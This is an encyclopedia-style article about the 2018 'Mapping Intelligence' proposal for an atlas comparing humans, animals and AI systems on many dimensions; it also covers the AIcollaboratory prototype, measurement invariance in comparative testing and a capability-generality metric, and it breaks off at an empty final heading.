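# "Mapping Intelligence" and the proposed atlas of natural and artificial intelligence

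## Intelligence as a scale and as a space

*Mapping Intelligence* (Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2018) proposed an atlas of intelligence, an open repository of information about cognitive systems: humans, other animals, AI systems, hybrids of people and machines, and groups of any of these. The atlas was intended to help researchers compare all these systems on many dimensions, such as social skill or working memory, instead of ranking them as more or less intelligent.

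Bhatnagar and colleagues presented the paper at PT-AI 2017, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Leeds on 4 and 5 November. Springer published it in the proceedings in August 2018. Twelve of the sixteen authors listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, as an affiliation. Their fields included philosophy of science (Anna Alexandrova), psychology (Lucy Cheke) and robotics (Alan Winfield). The corresponding author was José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia.

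The *Kinds of intelligence* programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had much the same ultimate aim, "mapping the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or hybrid. The organisers hoped such a map would improve predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Six of the ten people whom the University of Cambridge lists for the programme also co-wrote the atlas paper, including the programme's director, Marta Halina.

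### One line or many dimensions

The idea of ranking minds on a single scale is far older than AI. The *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, placed every being above or below every other, rising from stones through plants, animals, humans and angels to God. Bhatnagar and colleagues reproduce a version from 1579. Darwin replaced the ladder with a branching tree, because living species share ancestors and none is a stage on the way to another, but people kept ranking minds from lower to higher.

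Psychologists developed a more credible single measure of intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, whether the tests cover vocabulary, arithmetic or spatial puzzles. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a common factor behind these correlations, the g factor, and it does account for much of the variation in people's scores. But statisticians calculate g from the scores of one population on one set of tests, so it describes how people differ from one another. A strong g among humans doesn't show whether a crow, an ant colony and a chess program belong on the same scale.

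People still often rank AI on a single scale of intelligence. In October 2017, Business Insider quoted the head of AI research at Facebook as saying that AI was not even close to a rat in general intelligence. Bhatnagar and colleagues cite this remark alongside an older ambition to build machines that behave like an earwig. They complain that nobody who makes these comparisons specifies which capabilities they mean. They would rather compare the rat's cognitive profile, its separate scores on several dimensions, with that of a particular AI system to see where the two differ.

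"Mapping Intelligence" traces this wider view to the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who wrote in 1984 of a "space of possible minds". The cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) that this space holds the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every AI that anyone might build. Sloman expected many separate discontinuities between things with minds and things without, and rejected both a single boundary and a smooth continuum. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he later urged researchers to look beyond adult humans and work out which sets of requirements, or niches, different sorts of mind satisfy.

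A scale and a space also differ in plain mathematical terms. One scale ranks any two systems. If each system has a list of scores instead, a ranking follows only where one of them does at least as well as the other on every dimension. Where each leads on something, somebody has to decide how much each dimension counts, and different weights can produce different winners. (The technology writer Kevin Kelly built an argument against superhuman AI on this many-dimensional picture in 2017.)

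### The earlier maps

Bhatnagar and colleagues collected many maps of minds drawn before 2017. The closest to the old ladder is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's Tower of Generate and Test, from 1995. Its single axis is how a creature finds better behaviour. On the ground floor, Darwinian creatures adapt only across generations, through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, one floor up, also learn within a lifetime by trying actions and repeating the ones that work. Popperian creatures first try actions out in an inner model, where they can safely discard the bad ones. Gregorian creatures, at the top, use tools that others have made, especially language. Dennett based the floors on his argument that all adaptive improvement depends on generating options and testing them. Dennett (2018) said that the tower marks a few landmark differences in "idealized, oversimplified terms".

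In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) considered the concern of two psychologists, Russell Gray and Alex Taylor, that a tower is too much like the *scala naturae*. He checked the floors against experiments on animal learning. Between the Darwinian and Skinnerian floors he added Humean creatures, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell, without trial and error. A 2013 review of invertebrate studies reported this kind of learning in most of the animal groups it covered, and learning from reward in fewer. Spiders and wasps, for instance, had shown only the first. So every Skinnerian creature seems to be Humean too, which supports the order of those floors.

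Higher up, the order breaks down. Godfrey-Smith thinks it possible that bees can map their surroundings, handle abstract relations such as "larger than" and imitate, but have no rich notion of cause, while octopuses can imitate and map but make little use of abstraction. New Caledonian crows failed a test of causal reasoning that two-year-old children passed. His diagram therefore begins as a column and then fans out. Because some of the paths can rejoin, he calls it "not strictly a tree", although the atlas paper presents it as one. The diagram's weak point is missing evidence, since the 2013 review lists what experimenters have demonstrated, and an animal may be absent from a branch only because nobody has run the right experiment.

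The roboticist Hans Moravec worked with quantities. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted animals and machines by processing power, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), against memory in megabytes, with both axes logarithmic. An entity's position is the power and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. Nobody had such a computer for a mouse or a human, so Moravec reasoned from the retina. It makes about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each one:

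1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS. He estimated its memory at 100 million megabytes, based on one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. His estimate for a housefly, which has 100,000 neurons, was 100 MIPS, the same as Navlab, a self-driving vehicle of the time.

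A reader can at least check this arithmetic, but nearly every position on the processing axis depends on one conversion factor. The two axes are also less independent than they appear. Moravec found about one megabyte per MIPS in brains, as in computers, so an animal with a bigger brain sits higher on both axes. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is hard to place because its position depends on the task. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS for chess and 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

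Shanahan's 2016 map has human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other, and he positioned entities on it by his own judgement. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) redraws the map and calls its purpose "purely rhetorical", since one has to assume that both concepts make sense and that entities can be ordered by them. A brick is in the bottom left corner. Shanahan leaves the bottom right, where highly conscious and utterly unhuman beings would go, empty because, he argues, the concept of consciousness does not apply to behaviour nobody can interpret. Chatbots are hard to place because their use of language is very human-like, yet in other ways they are stranger than a bee or an octopus, which have bodies and share an ancestry with humans. Shanahan puts them at the edge of the empty region. The difficulty of placing them suggests that human-likeness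 is several traits rather than one.

Winfield (2017), in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, used four dimensions. In a star plot the axes radiate from a centre, and a line joining a system's scores gives it a shape. Winfield's axes are:

- morphological intelligence, which a body has through its build, as when a Mars rover's wheels ride over a rock without any instruction from its computer;
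- swarm intelligence, the self-organised behaviour of groups such as ant colonies;
- individual intelligence, which covers instinct and learning on one's own;
- social intelligence, or learning from others.

Humans score higher than ants on the last two axes and lower on the first two, so neither ranks higher overall. His example robots scored on at most two axes, while the animals he compared them with scored on at least three. He offered this as one reason why robots fall so far short of animals.

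That explanation depends on the accuracy of the scores, which Winfield called "crude guesses". He wondered whether a crocodile really has half the individual intelligence of a human, as his diagram implies. As a first step towards measurement, he suggested counting the actions available to a robot at a given moment. Even this requires deciding whether one action is something like running the left motor or something like driving safely to the charger.

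The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner did have data, from a survey published in 2007 of how much mind people ascribe to different characters, from robots to the dead. They analyzed the answers with a statistical method that finds the few axes along which ratings vary most, and found two: agency, roughly the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. This map is broad and its positions come from real responses, but those responses are opinions, and people may be quite wrong about what a robot can do or feel.

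### Figurative and measured maps

Bhatnagar and colleagues divide the collection into figurative and measured maps. Positions in figurative maps come from general knowledge and intuition, while those in measured maps come from test results or other collected data. The loosest figurative map, in Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), shows overlapping sets of minds with arbitrary sizes and locations. Bhatnagar and colleagues' examples of measured maps include comparisons of crows with monkeys on working memory and of AI systems with people on image recognition, as well as a battery of tests that Herrmann and colleagues gave to apes and children.

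"Mapping Intelligence" mainly observes that maps covering many kinds of system are mostly figurative, while maps based on measurement mostly cover two or three kinds. A researcher can guess where an octopus belongs on a map, but measuring it against a robot requires a test that both can take. Few test batteries work across species, let alone for software.

The division is only approximate. Moravec calculated his positions from counts of neurons, synapses and instructions, and Godfrey-Smith's lower floors are based on published experiments, yet both are classed as figurative. The mind survey avoids the trade-off only because it measures beliefs about minds. Charts based on real data can also mislead. Those of AI performance on Atari video games usually express each program's score as a percentage of a human's, so humans always score 100. Bhatnagar and colleagues call this a Ptolemaic model,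 after the astronomy that put the Earth at the centre. Such a chart is useful for comparing programs, but it hides how differently people and programs get their scores. The programs of the time needed far more play to reach the human level than a person, who needed at most a few million frames.

Breadth and measurement were needed together mainly because informal comparison had served the field badly. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker thought the jobs of gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades, because perception and action seemed so hard for machines. By 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng was saying almost the reverse, that a mental task which takes a typical person under a second could probably be automated. Bhatnagar and colleagues also worried about how to interpret recent successes. AI could beat people at most video games and board games, but it used orders of magnitude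 more training data and computing power. Policymakers could not tell from a high score on one task whether a new technique was a narrow improvement or a sign of some more general ability, and decisions about research priorities and safety depended on the difference. They might be able to tell if AI systems, animals and humans had been measured and compared on the same dimensions.

"Mapping Intelligence" also predicted that people's position on the map would change. Average IQ scores had risen in many countries, satellite navigation seemed to be eroding people's ability to find their way, and digital assistants were expected to change human abilities further. A map that used humans as a fixed reference point would not show these changes.

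"Mapping Intelligence" listed causal reasoning, theory of mind (working out what others think), metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and compositionality (building new ideas out of familiar parts) among the abilities that seemed furthest from AI's reach. The list rested on the same sort of informal judgement that the paper was meant to replace, and language models have since made it out of date. By March 2025, Shanahan was describing systems that summarise papers, write code and converse fluently, and whose early weaknesses in reasoning were already fading.

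## What the atlas was meant to contain and what was built

Bhatnagar and colleagues planned to replace that kind of judgement with data from an online platform with three parts. An inventory would list cognitive systems. A catalogue would describe behavioural tests and, where possible, group them into batteries that measure a broader dimension. A repository would record how each system had done on each test. Researchers from many fields would fill all three, and anyone could then draw maps from the contents.

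### Drawing a map

The comparison of apes and children by Herrmann and colleagues shows how this would work. The inventory would have one entry each for human children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The catalogue would describe the tests, sorted into those about the physical world and those about other individuals, and the repository would hold the scores. To make a map, a user would select the three groups and plot physical skill against social skill. The user could then split social skill back into separate tests, or replace one axis with a non-behavioural measure such as energy use. Adding a fourth species, or a robot that could take the tests, would require one more inventory entry and scores from the same tests.

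Maps could also show change. Bhatnagar and colleagues redrew data from the psychologist K. Warner Schaie on two abilities, inductive reasoning and working with numbers. The usual chart plots each ability as a line over time. The redrawn version gives each ability its own axis and uses a path to join a population's successive positions. One path follows people as they age and another follows the rise in test scores between generations, so a reader can see whether the two changes run in the same direction. The atlas was supposed to map changes in AI systems in the same way and show where they seemed to be heading.

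### Why there was no list of dimensions

The specification doesn't name the dimensions. Researchers disagreed about which attributes matter most in the study of cognition, and Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted the atlas to accommodate all sides. They left it to users to create and refine the dimensions, and described only what users should be able to do with them:

- merge several dimensions into one, or split a broad skill into more basic mechanisms;
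- filter the records and join data from different sources;
- plot behavioural traits against physical, computational or evolutionary ones;
- build new entities out of recorded ones, such as a population out of individuals.

The records were to be observations that favoured no particular hypothesis, so that people with rival theories could work from the same data. "Mapping Intelligence" accepts that every measurement relies on some theory, and asks only that the assumptions be as explicit as possible.

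This was probably the only way to get philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers onto one platform, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is whether a combined score measures a real trait. Software can average a maze score and a memory score even if they are unrelated, so somebody still has to argue that the average means something. Two users with different arguments will draw different maps from the same records.

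### The needs behind the design

Because the atlas was to cover such a wide range of systems, Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed to compare them by what they do, and to consider their structure only as far as it affects behaviour. Biologists classify living things largely by their genes, which software doesn't have. The inventory could include plants, corporations, swarms and people with AI assistants. They also wanted to include extinct animals and superseded AI systems, so that the atlas could cover the history of intelligence. Even imaginary beings could be included, to help researchers think about the gaps in a map and whether anything could exist there.

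Hybrids and groups presented a different problem. A person working with an AI assistant may have abilities that neither has alone, and tests borrowed from human psychology or animal research may miss them. The authors hoped that placing very different systems side by side would encourage researchers to devise more universal tests. This plan was somewhat circular, because the atlas needed such tests to fill its broadest maps. "Mapping Intelligence" advised thinking big, starting small and beginning with whichever parts were easiest to build.

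One proposed use of the atlas was to revise Morgan's canon, C. Lloyd Morgan's rule in animal psychology that an animal's behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. The rule assumes a single scale of psychological development, which makes it awkward to apply to a chess program or an ant colony. Bhatnagar and colleagues thought an atlas could help researchers extend or overhaul it for such cases, but they didn't work out how.

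"Mapping Intelligence" also reviewed similar resources in other fields. Biologists had the Catalogue of Life; neuroscientists had the Cognitive Atlas, which links human mental functions to the tasks that test them; and machine-learning researchers had OpenML, where people share datasets and experimental results. None of these focused on behaviour across both natural and artificial systems. The AI collections seldom grouped tasks by ability, and usually compared specialised programs with an average human.

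### The survey of potential users

A shared platform needs users and contributors, so Bhatnagar and colleagues ran a preliminary survey among researchers and other potential users in AI, animal cognition, psychology, philosophy, design and other fields. It asked about the proposed motivations, applications, dimensions and kinds of system. The team was looking for omissions, duplicates and features that nobody wanted, and paid most attention to the open comments from critics. The answers were "positive in general", but the team did not treat this as validation.

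The paper doesn't give the number of respondents or describe the criticisms, and leaves those details to a separate technical report, *A First Survey on an Atlas of Intelligence*. The favourable response is weak evidence of demand in any case, because saying that an atlas would be useful takes much less effort than contributing data to one.

The comments had at least one visible effect, drawing attention to maps of collective intelligence. The paper's example plots the members of two invented groups of five by IQ and sensitivity to other people. Three more points for each group mark its average, maximum and minimum on each trait. Any of these points could represent the group, and the right choice presumably depends on the task. For example, a team may solve a puzzle as soon as its cleverest member does, but its least tactful member may stop it from working together.

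### The AIcollaboratory

Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the paper, later built a prototype, the AIcollaboratory. They presented it as aligned with the atlas initiative, and it has the same three parts. The European Commission took it up through AI Watch, a service launched in December 2018 to monitor the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. In *AI Watch* (2020), Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Emilia Gómez made it the centre of their method for tracking AI progress. By then, Martínez-Plumed and Gómez both worked at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

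The AIcollaboratory is a relational database, a set of linked tables. *Tracking AI*, a short 2020 conference paper by Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez, describes its structure as a "who", a "what" and a "how" for every stored result. The agent table records the system that took the test, the task table records the test, and the method table records how the experimenters ran it. A fourth table holds the score.

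One example the builders give is Gorila's result on the Atari 2600 game Alien. Gorila is a game-playing program from 2015 that learned by trial and error on many processors at once.

| Table | What it records |
|---|---|
| Agent | Gorila: a deep reinforcement learning system, dated July 2015, with 100 parallel workers |
| Task | Alien: an Atari 2600 game, released in 1982, in the action genre |
| Method | 200 million frames of training, 49 test games, "human starts" |
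| Result | 813.5, measured as game score |

The method table matters because the same program can score differently under different procedures. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) explains that with human starts, each test game begins from a position sampled from 100 games played by experts. The main alternative is to begin with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. The two procedures vary the start of the game in different ways, so a chart that mixed them could show differences between programs that were really caused by the procedures.

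The same tables can include people. The builders' examples include a human Atari player as an agent, classified as *Homo sapiens* and placed among the apes. A person's score on Alien would then be another result to compare with Gorila's, instead of the fixed 100 per cent baseline for every program in a chart.

The database also allows for disagreement over dimensions by giving every classification a named source and a weight between 0 and 1. For example, it can record different authors' views on how much common sense is required by Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only with some everyday knowledge. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that no single hierarchy of abilities is the true one, so users should be able to build several from the same tasks.

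This follows the atlas's specification quite closely, but somebody has to enter the classifications. The example entry for Alien gives the game's release year and genre, but classifies it only as an Atari 2600 game, with a weight of 1. It doesn't mention memory, planning or reaction speed, so somebody searching for evidence about planning would not find Gorila's score until a contributor had linked the game to planning and defended the link.

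### How much it held

On 25 November 2019 the AIcollaboratory held 1,800 agents, 581 tasks and 6,720 results, according to Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. That is a lot of data for a prototype, but it is thin for drawing cognitive profiles. If every agent had taken every task once, the repository would have needed more than a million results:

1,800 agents × 581 tasks = 1,045,800 possible pairs

6,720 results ÷ 1,045,800 pairs ≈ 0.6%

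So at least 99 per cent of the grid was empty, and the average agent had fewer than four results. Some programs, such as Gorila, have scores for dozens of games, so many others must have had only one or two results.

Gaps this large limit the statistical method the builders had in mind. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wanted to move from tasks to capabilities, the hidden traits that would explain why a system does well on some tasks and badly on others. They pointed to item response theory, a technique from human testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The technique needs many systems to take the same tasks, or at least tasks linked by shared test-takers. Without such links, it can't compare a program tested only on images with one tested only on translation.

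The web interface organized results by task. A user could choose image classification, for instance, and see how different systems had scored on several benchmarks, or follow the best results on one benchmark over time. This was useful for monitoring progress, but fell some way short of the atlas's aim of comparing a rat's profile with a program's.

### From all intelligence to AI

The builders described the AIcollaboratory's scope differently in different places. The documentation with their public code lists humans, other animals, AI systems, hybrids and collectives, as the atlas proposal did, and adds a fourth part, a collection of theories and classifications of intelligence. In the Commission report, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe a repository with the original three parts for "all kinds of AI systems, hybrids and collectives thereof", which leaves out humans and other animals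 as subjects in their own right. Their conference paper from the same year still includes natural intelligence.

AI Watch's purpose probably explains why the version that was built was narrower. The European Commission wanted to know what AI could do and what this meant for Europe's economy, and it had little reason to pay for data on animals. The Commission's *AI Collaboratory* page describes links from benchmark results to jobs and skills, which would help a government but would be of little use in comparative psychology.

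The data sources also favoured AI. The atlas was supposed to grow through contributions from many disciplines, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues planned to import most of their data from existing repositories, downloading it automatically where possible and otherwise extracting it from web pages. Their three main sources all dealt with AI or machine learning: OpenML, Eckersley and Nasser's collection, and Papers with Code, a site that matched machine-learning papers with their software and benchmark scores. A list of possible additions included the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that used tasks from research on animal cognition, but its competitors were also AI programs.

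### The Atlas of Intelligences

A later project at Cambridge covered a similarly wide range of systems but dropped the database of scores. With funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence set out to create an "Atlas of Intelligences", a single resource that would collect and summarise research on everything from bacteria and bee colonies to machines. The project's premise was that researchers who study different forms of intelligence work in separate disciplines, from neuroscience to anthropology, and struggle to follow one another's findings or see how they fit together.

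The white paper by Boyle, Cooperrider and colleagues in *The Atlas of Intelligences* reports on a scoping study for this resource. Three of its five authors, Lucy Cheke, Marta Halina and Stephen Cave, had also worked on the 2017 proposal. The project team surveyed potential users again, but asked more practical questions about what difficulties they had in accessing research on intelligence and which additional resources they would value.

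The change of aim removes the most difficult requirement, which was to measure different kinds of intelligence in a comparable way. An atlas of research can put a study of octopus learning next to one on robot learning even if the researchers measured different things. But without comparable measurements, readers can't use it to compare how fast the octopus and the robot learned, or to judge whether a new AI system had moved closer to either. It would help people find the evidence for a measured map, but they would have to do the measuring themselves.

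The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes only one completed step, the scoping study, and invites interested readers to watch for announcements. The Templeton World Charity Foundation has meanwhile continued to fund the field. It supports the Global Research Centre for Diverse Intelligences (GRCDI) at the University of St Andrews, which studies animal cognition, human creativity and AGI and is meant to build on the previous five years of work. Some of GRCDI's plans resemble the 2017 proposal to use the atlas in schools and museums. GRCDI (2025) announced exhibits with Edinburgh Zoo and the World Association of Zoos and Aquariums, and a 2027 summer school for secondary students.

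### Keeping a shared repository alive

The AIcollaboratory's builders, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, warned that many projects like theirs never attract enough momentum, funding or popularity and soon stop. They planned to cooperate with similar projects and AI research centres, and to involve CLAIRE and ELLIS, two networks of European AI researchers. They also intended to update the data every year and hold two annual workshops, one at a major AI conference and one at the Joint Research Centre, where researchers could try the tool and suggest improvements.

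Martínez-Plumed and colleagues relied mainly on the European Commission to keep the work going, writing that membership of its AI Watch "ensures future stability and continuity". But AI Watch ran only from 2018 to 2022. A broader Scientific AI Hub has replaced it, according to the Commission's *AI Watch* page, updated in May 2026. The Commission lists reports on national strategies, public-sector use and investment among AI Watch's key outcomes, but not the AIcollaboratory. AI Watch's dashboards on the AI landscape and investment are still online, but their data has not been updated since 2020.

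The Commission's page on the AIcollaboratory still describes it as "being created". The Joint Research Centre (2018) has a catalogue entry for AI Watch's data, last modified in June 2022. Its datasets include an index of 22 indicators and a timeline of AI breakthroughs, but not the AIcollaboratory's results. The builders' code remains public, with a workshop still listed as "TBA". This suggests that the project had stalled by the time AI Watch closed.

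Some of the AIcollaboratory's sources have fared better than others. Eckersley and Nasser, who worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, were active on their collection only in 2017, so it was about two years out of date when the AIcollaboratory's builders counted their records. Eckersley and Nasser had merged data from earlier collections of chess ratings, image-recognition scores and speech-recognition results, so an entry could reach the AIcollaboratory third-hand. Such copying saves a lot of work, but it makes a repository depend on people who have not promised to continue theirs.

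Papers with Code was much larger. In an earlier blog post, Robert Stojnic, one of its creators, counted more than 1,500 leaderboards and 18,000 papers. The site shut down in July 2025, as Coursera reports, but its licence allowed anyone to copy the data, which remains publicly available. In May 2026 an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face revived the site at a new address. A week after the launch, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) described its first additions, including leaderboards that can show several measures for one benchmark.

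Open licences have so far protected this data better than institutional backing protected the AIcollaboratory. Somebody could refill the AIcollaboratory's tables with the public code and the surviving data, but they would still hold mostly AI benchmark results, because the scores for animals, and most of those for people, would have to come from laboratories that use different tests.

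## Whether animals, humans and machines can be measured on the same dimensions

An atlas could place a crow and a robot on the same axis only if the test behind it measured the same trait in both, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. A test can easily lack this property, even within one species. Most male marmosets, unlike most females, are red-green colour-blind, so a memory test that hid food under red and green cups would partly measure colour vision. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, describe researchers who avoided this problem by using blue and yellow objects, or black and white ones.

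The more universal tests that Bhatnagar and colleagues hoped for would need measurement invariance, meaning that a score measures the same thing in every group tested. Hernández-Orallo argues in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that tests designed for people do not have this property outside the human population, or even beyond adults. His main example is IQ puzzles. People who are good at them are usually good at many other things, but the programs that researchers built to solve them could do nothing else, so the same score meant something different.

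### The battery for apes and children

The Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007, is about as favourable a case as the atlas could have, because it compares close relatives on the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks cover space, quantity and causality, and the social tasks include following another's gaze and judging whether somebody is paying attention.

Children aged two and a half did about as well on the physical tasks as chimpanzees with a mean age of ten, but they beat both chimpanzees and orangutans on the social tasks. A single total score would have hidden this difference. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues took these results as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, which should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task.

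The two axes may not mean the same thing for a child and an ape. Schubiger and colleagues point out that even when the task is physically identical for everyone, the comparison is fair only if each animal can perceive the materials, can handle the apparatus and wants to take part. Herrmann's team found that bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on the physical tasks, though not on the social ones. An ape's physical score therefore partly reflects its boldness, and if shyness held the apes back more than the children, their tie on the physical tasks understates what apes understand about objects.

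The gap on the social tasks is harder to interpret because some of the children's lead could come from the testing situation. When a human experimenter gives the cues, only the children are reading a member of their own species. Schubiger and colleagues also review other experiments in which chimpanzees were better at finding hidden food when the experimenter competed with them than when the experimenter tried to help, and in which orangutans with more human contact solved more problems.

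Other evidence supports the battery. When researchers retested some chimpanzees on 13 of the tasks two years later, overall performance was fairly stable, although it improved on four physical tasks and declined on a social one. Chimpanzees raised by their mothers and those raised in nurseries did equally well, which counts against familiarity with people as the main explanation. But the stability could partly reflect temperament, since a shy chimpanzee may still be shy two years later. Schubiger and colleagues consider such non-cognitive influences a minor source of error if experimenters control for them, but want several primate tests validated and perhaps redesigned.

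Results from more species have made the battery harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find them largely comparable to apes. These monkeys may rival apes, or the tasks may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them. Schubiger and colleagues cite other work in which average scores across diverse tasks rise from lemurs to great apes, which makes a problem with the tasks seem more likely but doesn't prove it.

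### Objections to shared dimensions

Even with a perfectly fair set of tasks, researchers must still decide how to group them. Bhatnagar and colleagues raised this problem and left the grouping to users, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues agreed when they built the AIcollaboratory. Hernández-Orallo gives a reason to distrust groupings taken from human psychology. Two abilities may be grouped together in human tests only because they happen to be correlated in our species, while two similar abilities may look separate because different human genes or brain modules handle them. Outside the atlas team, *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* questions the assumption that an animal's cognitive skills are linked in one broad intelligence.

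Hernández-Orallo replies with a list of 14 abilities that he and a co-author compiled from human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They kept two abilities separate if a natural or artificial system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This stops accidents of human biology from deciding the list, but the criterion is easy to meet, and people who imagine different systems could divide the abilities differently. The list also includes seeing and hearing but leaves out smell, which rats rely on heavily. A more practical safeguard is to store results task by task, as the atlas was meant to, so that people can regroup them.

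The atlas paper also criticizes human yardsticks, likening human-scaled Atari charts to Ptolemy's astronomy. Hernández-Orallo thinks percentiles of the human population are a better reference than the human average, but with percentiles, the same lead counts for more or less depending on how much people differ from one another. Suppose a program beats the average person by four points on each of two tests, and people's scores follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 2 points on one test and 20 on the other, the program is at about the 98th percentile on the first and the 58th on the second.

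He therefore recommends intrinsic scales, which do not depend on who takes the test. One such scale is the number of scents an animal has to remember, which is the same whether the animal is a rat or a dog.

A more philosophical worry is that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Hernández-Orallo discusses this under the name Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's cues. Some AI systems did well on Winograd schemas by exploiting word order and other statistical patterns instead of using common sense. This matters for the atlas because it was meant to compare systems by their behavior.

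The best reply is to vary the test until the trick stops working. If every variation that defeats a program also defeats people, Hernández-Orallo accepts that the program may really be better. I find this mostly convincing as a defence of behavioural tests, because a difference in mechanism that never affects behaviour wouldn't mislead anyone about what a system can do. But nobody can try every variation, so equal scores on one set of tests are only provisional evidence of equal ability.

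### Measuring generality without a population

The g factor cannot measure how general a single animal or program is, because it describes how scores vary across a population. For software, the population is also arbitrary, since anyone can add hundreds of copies of one odd program to a sample and make all the others look unusual.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure that needs only one test-taker. All five authors had co-written the atlas paper. They sort tasks by difficulty, *h*, and plot the share that the system solves at each level, ψ(*h*). Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

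Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Two systems can have the same area under very differently shaped curves. To capture the shape, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues weight each success by its difficulty, which gives a second quantity, *M*. From this they calculate the spread, *S*, and define generality, Γ, as its reciprocal:

*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Γ = 1 ÷ *S*

Spread is zero when a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. It grows as the system misses easy tasks and solves harder ones.

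Suppose system A solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none above. System B solves half of the tasks at every level up to 8. System C fails every task up to difficulty 4 and solves every task above 4 and up to 8.

| System | Capability Ψ | *M* | Spread *S* | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | √(16 − 16) = 0 | infinite |
| B | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 16 | √(32 − 16) = 4 | 0.25 |
| C | 4 | 24 | √(48 − 16) ≈ 5.7 | about 0.18 |

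All three have the same capability, but only A is fully general in this sense. A is also the easiest to predict, since a task's difficulty is enough to tell whether A will solve it. For B, a prediction based on difficulty is no better than a coin toss. When difficulty scales differ between tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalised measure of generality that runs from −1 to 1. If the maximum difficulty is 8, A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores −1.

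They applied the measure to old and new data on people, other animals and machines:

| Test | Test-takers | Mean normalised generality |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 |
| Physical tasks | 53 orangutans | 0.74 |
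| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 |

These averages can't be used to rank the groups, because each test has its own tasks and measure of difficulty. Comparisons within a test are more informative. In the letter series, where the task is to find missing letters, two programs based on arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most people. They solved some difficult series that followed such progressions but missed simple ones that didn't. In object recognition, people had both the highest capability and the highest generality. People and macaques were right more than 60 per cent of the time on all the easiest images, but none of the neural networks were.

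On a benchmark of simple learning tasks, basic reinforcement-learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. In the odour-memory test, most rats' success rates barely changed as the number of odours increased. Researchers often score this test by counting correct choices before the first mistake, as if memory worked perfectly up to a limit and then failed, so the usual score may not describe a real memory limit.

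Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also looked for a trade-off between capability and generality. Charles Spearman's law of diminishing returns holds that the g factor is weaker among more able people. The equivalent in the new measures is that more capable systems are less general, but this pattern was clear in only one of the 13 analyses.

That exception shows how much the results depend on the measure of difficulty. It came from 419 programs that classified iris flowers into three species. One measure of a flower's difficulty is how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to another species. On this measure, more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32, and the most capable program was a neural network. Another measure is the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower. With the same flowers and programs, this measure gave a correlation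 of 0.11, and the most capable program was a linear classifier.

Some tests have no independent way to rate difficulty. For the orangutans, the researchers derived it from how the animals ranked against one another, so the measure again depends on the population tested. Generality is also measured only across the tasks in the test. The programs at the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship averaged 0.73 for generality, although they only played chess. An atlas could use the measure to compare systems that had taken the same test, but comparing them across tests would require a common scale of difficulty.

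### Rating the demands of tasks

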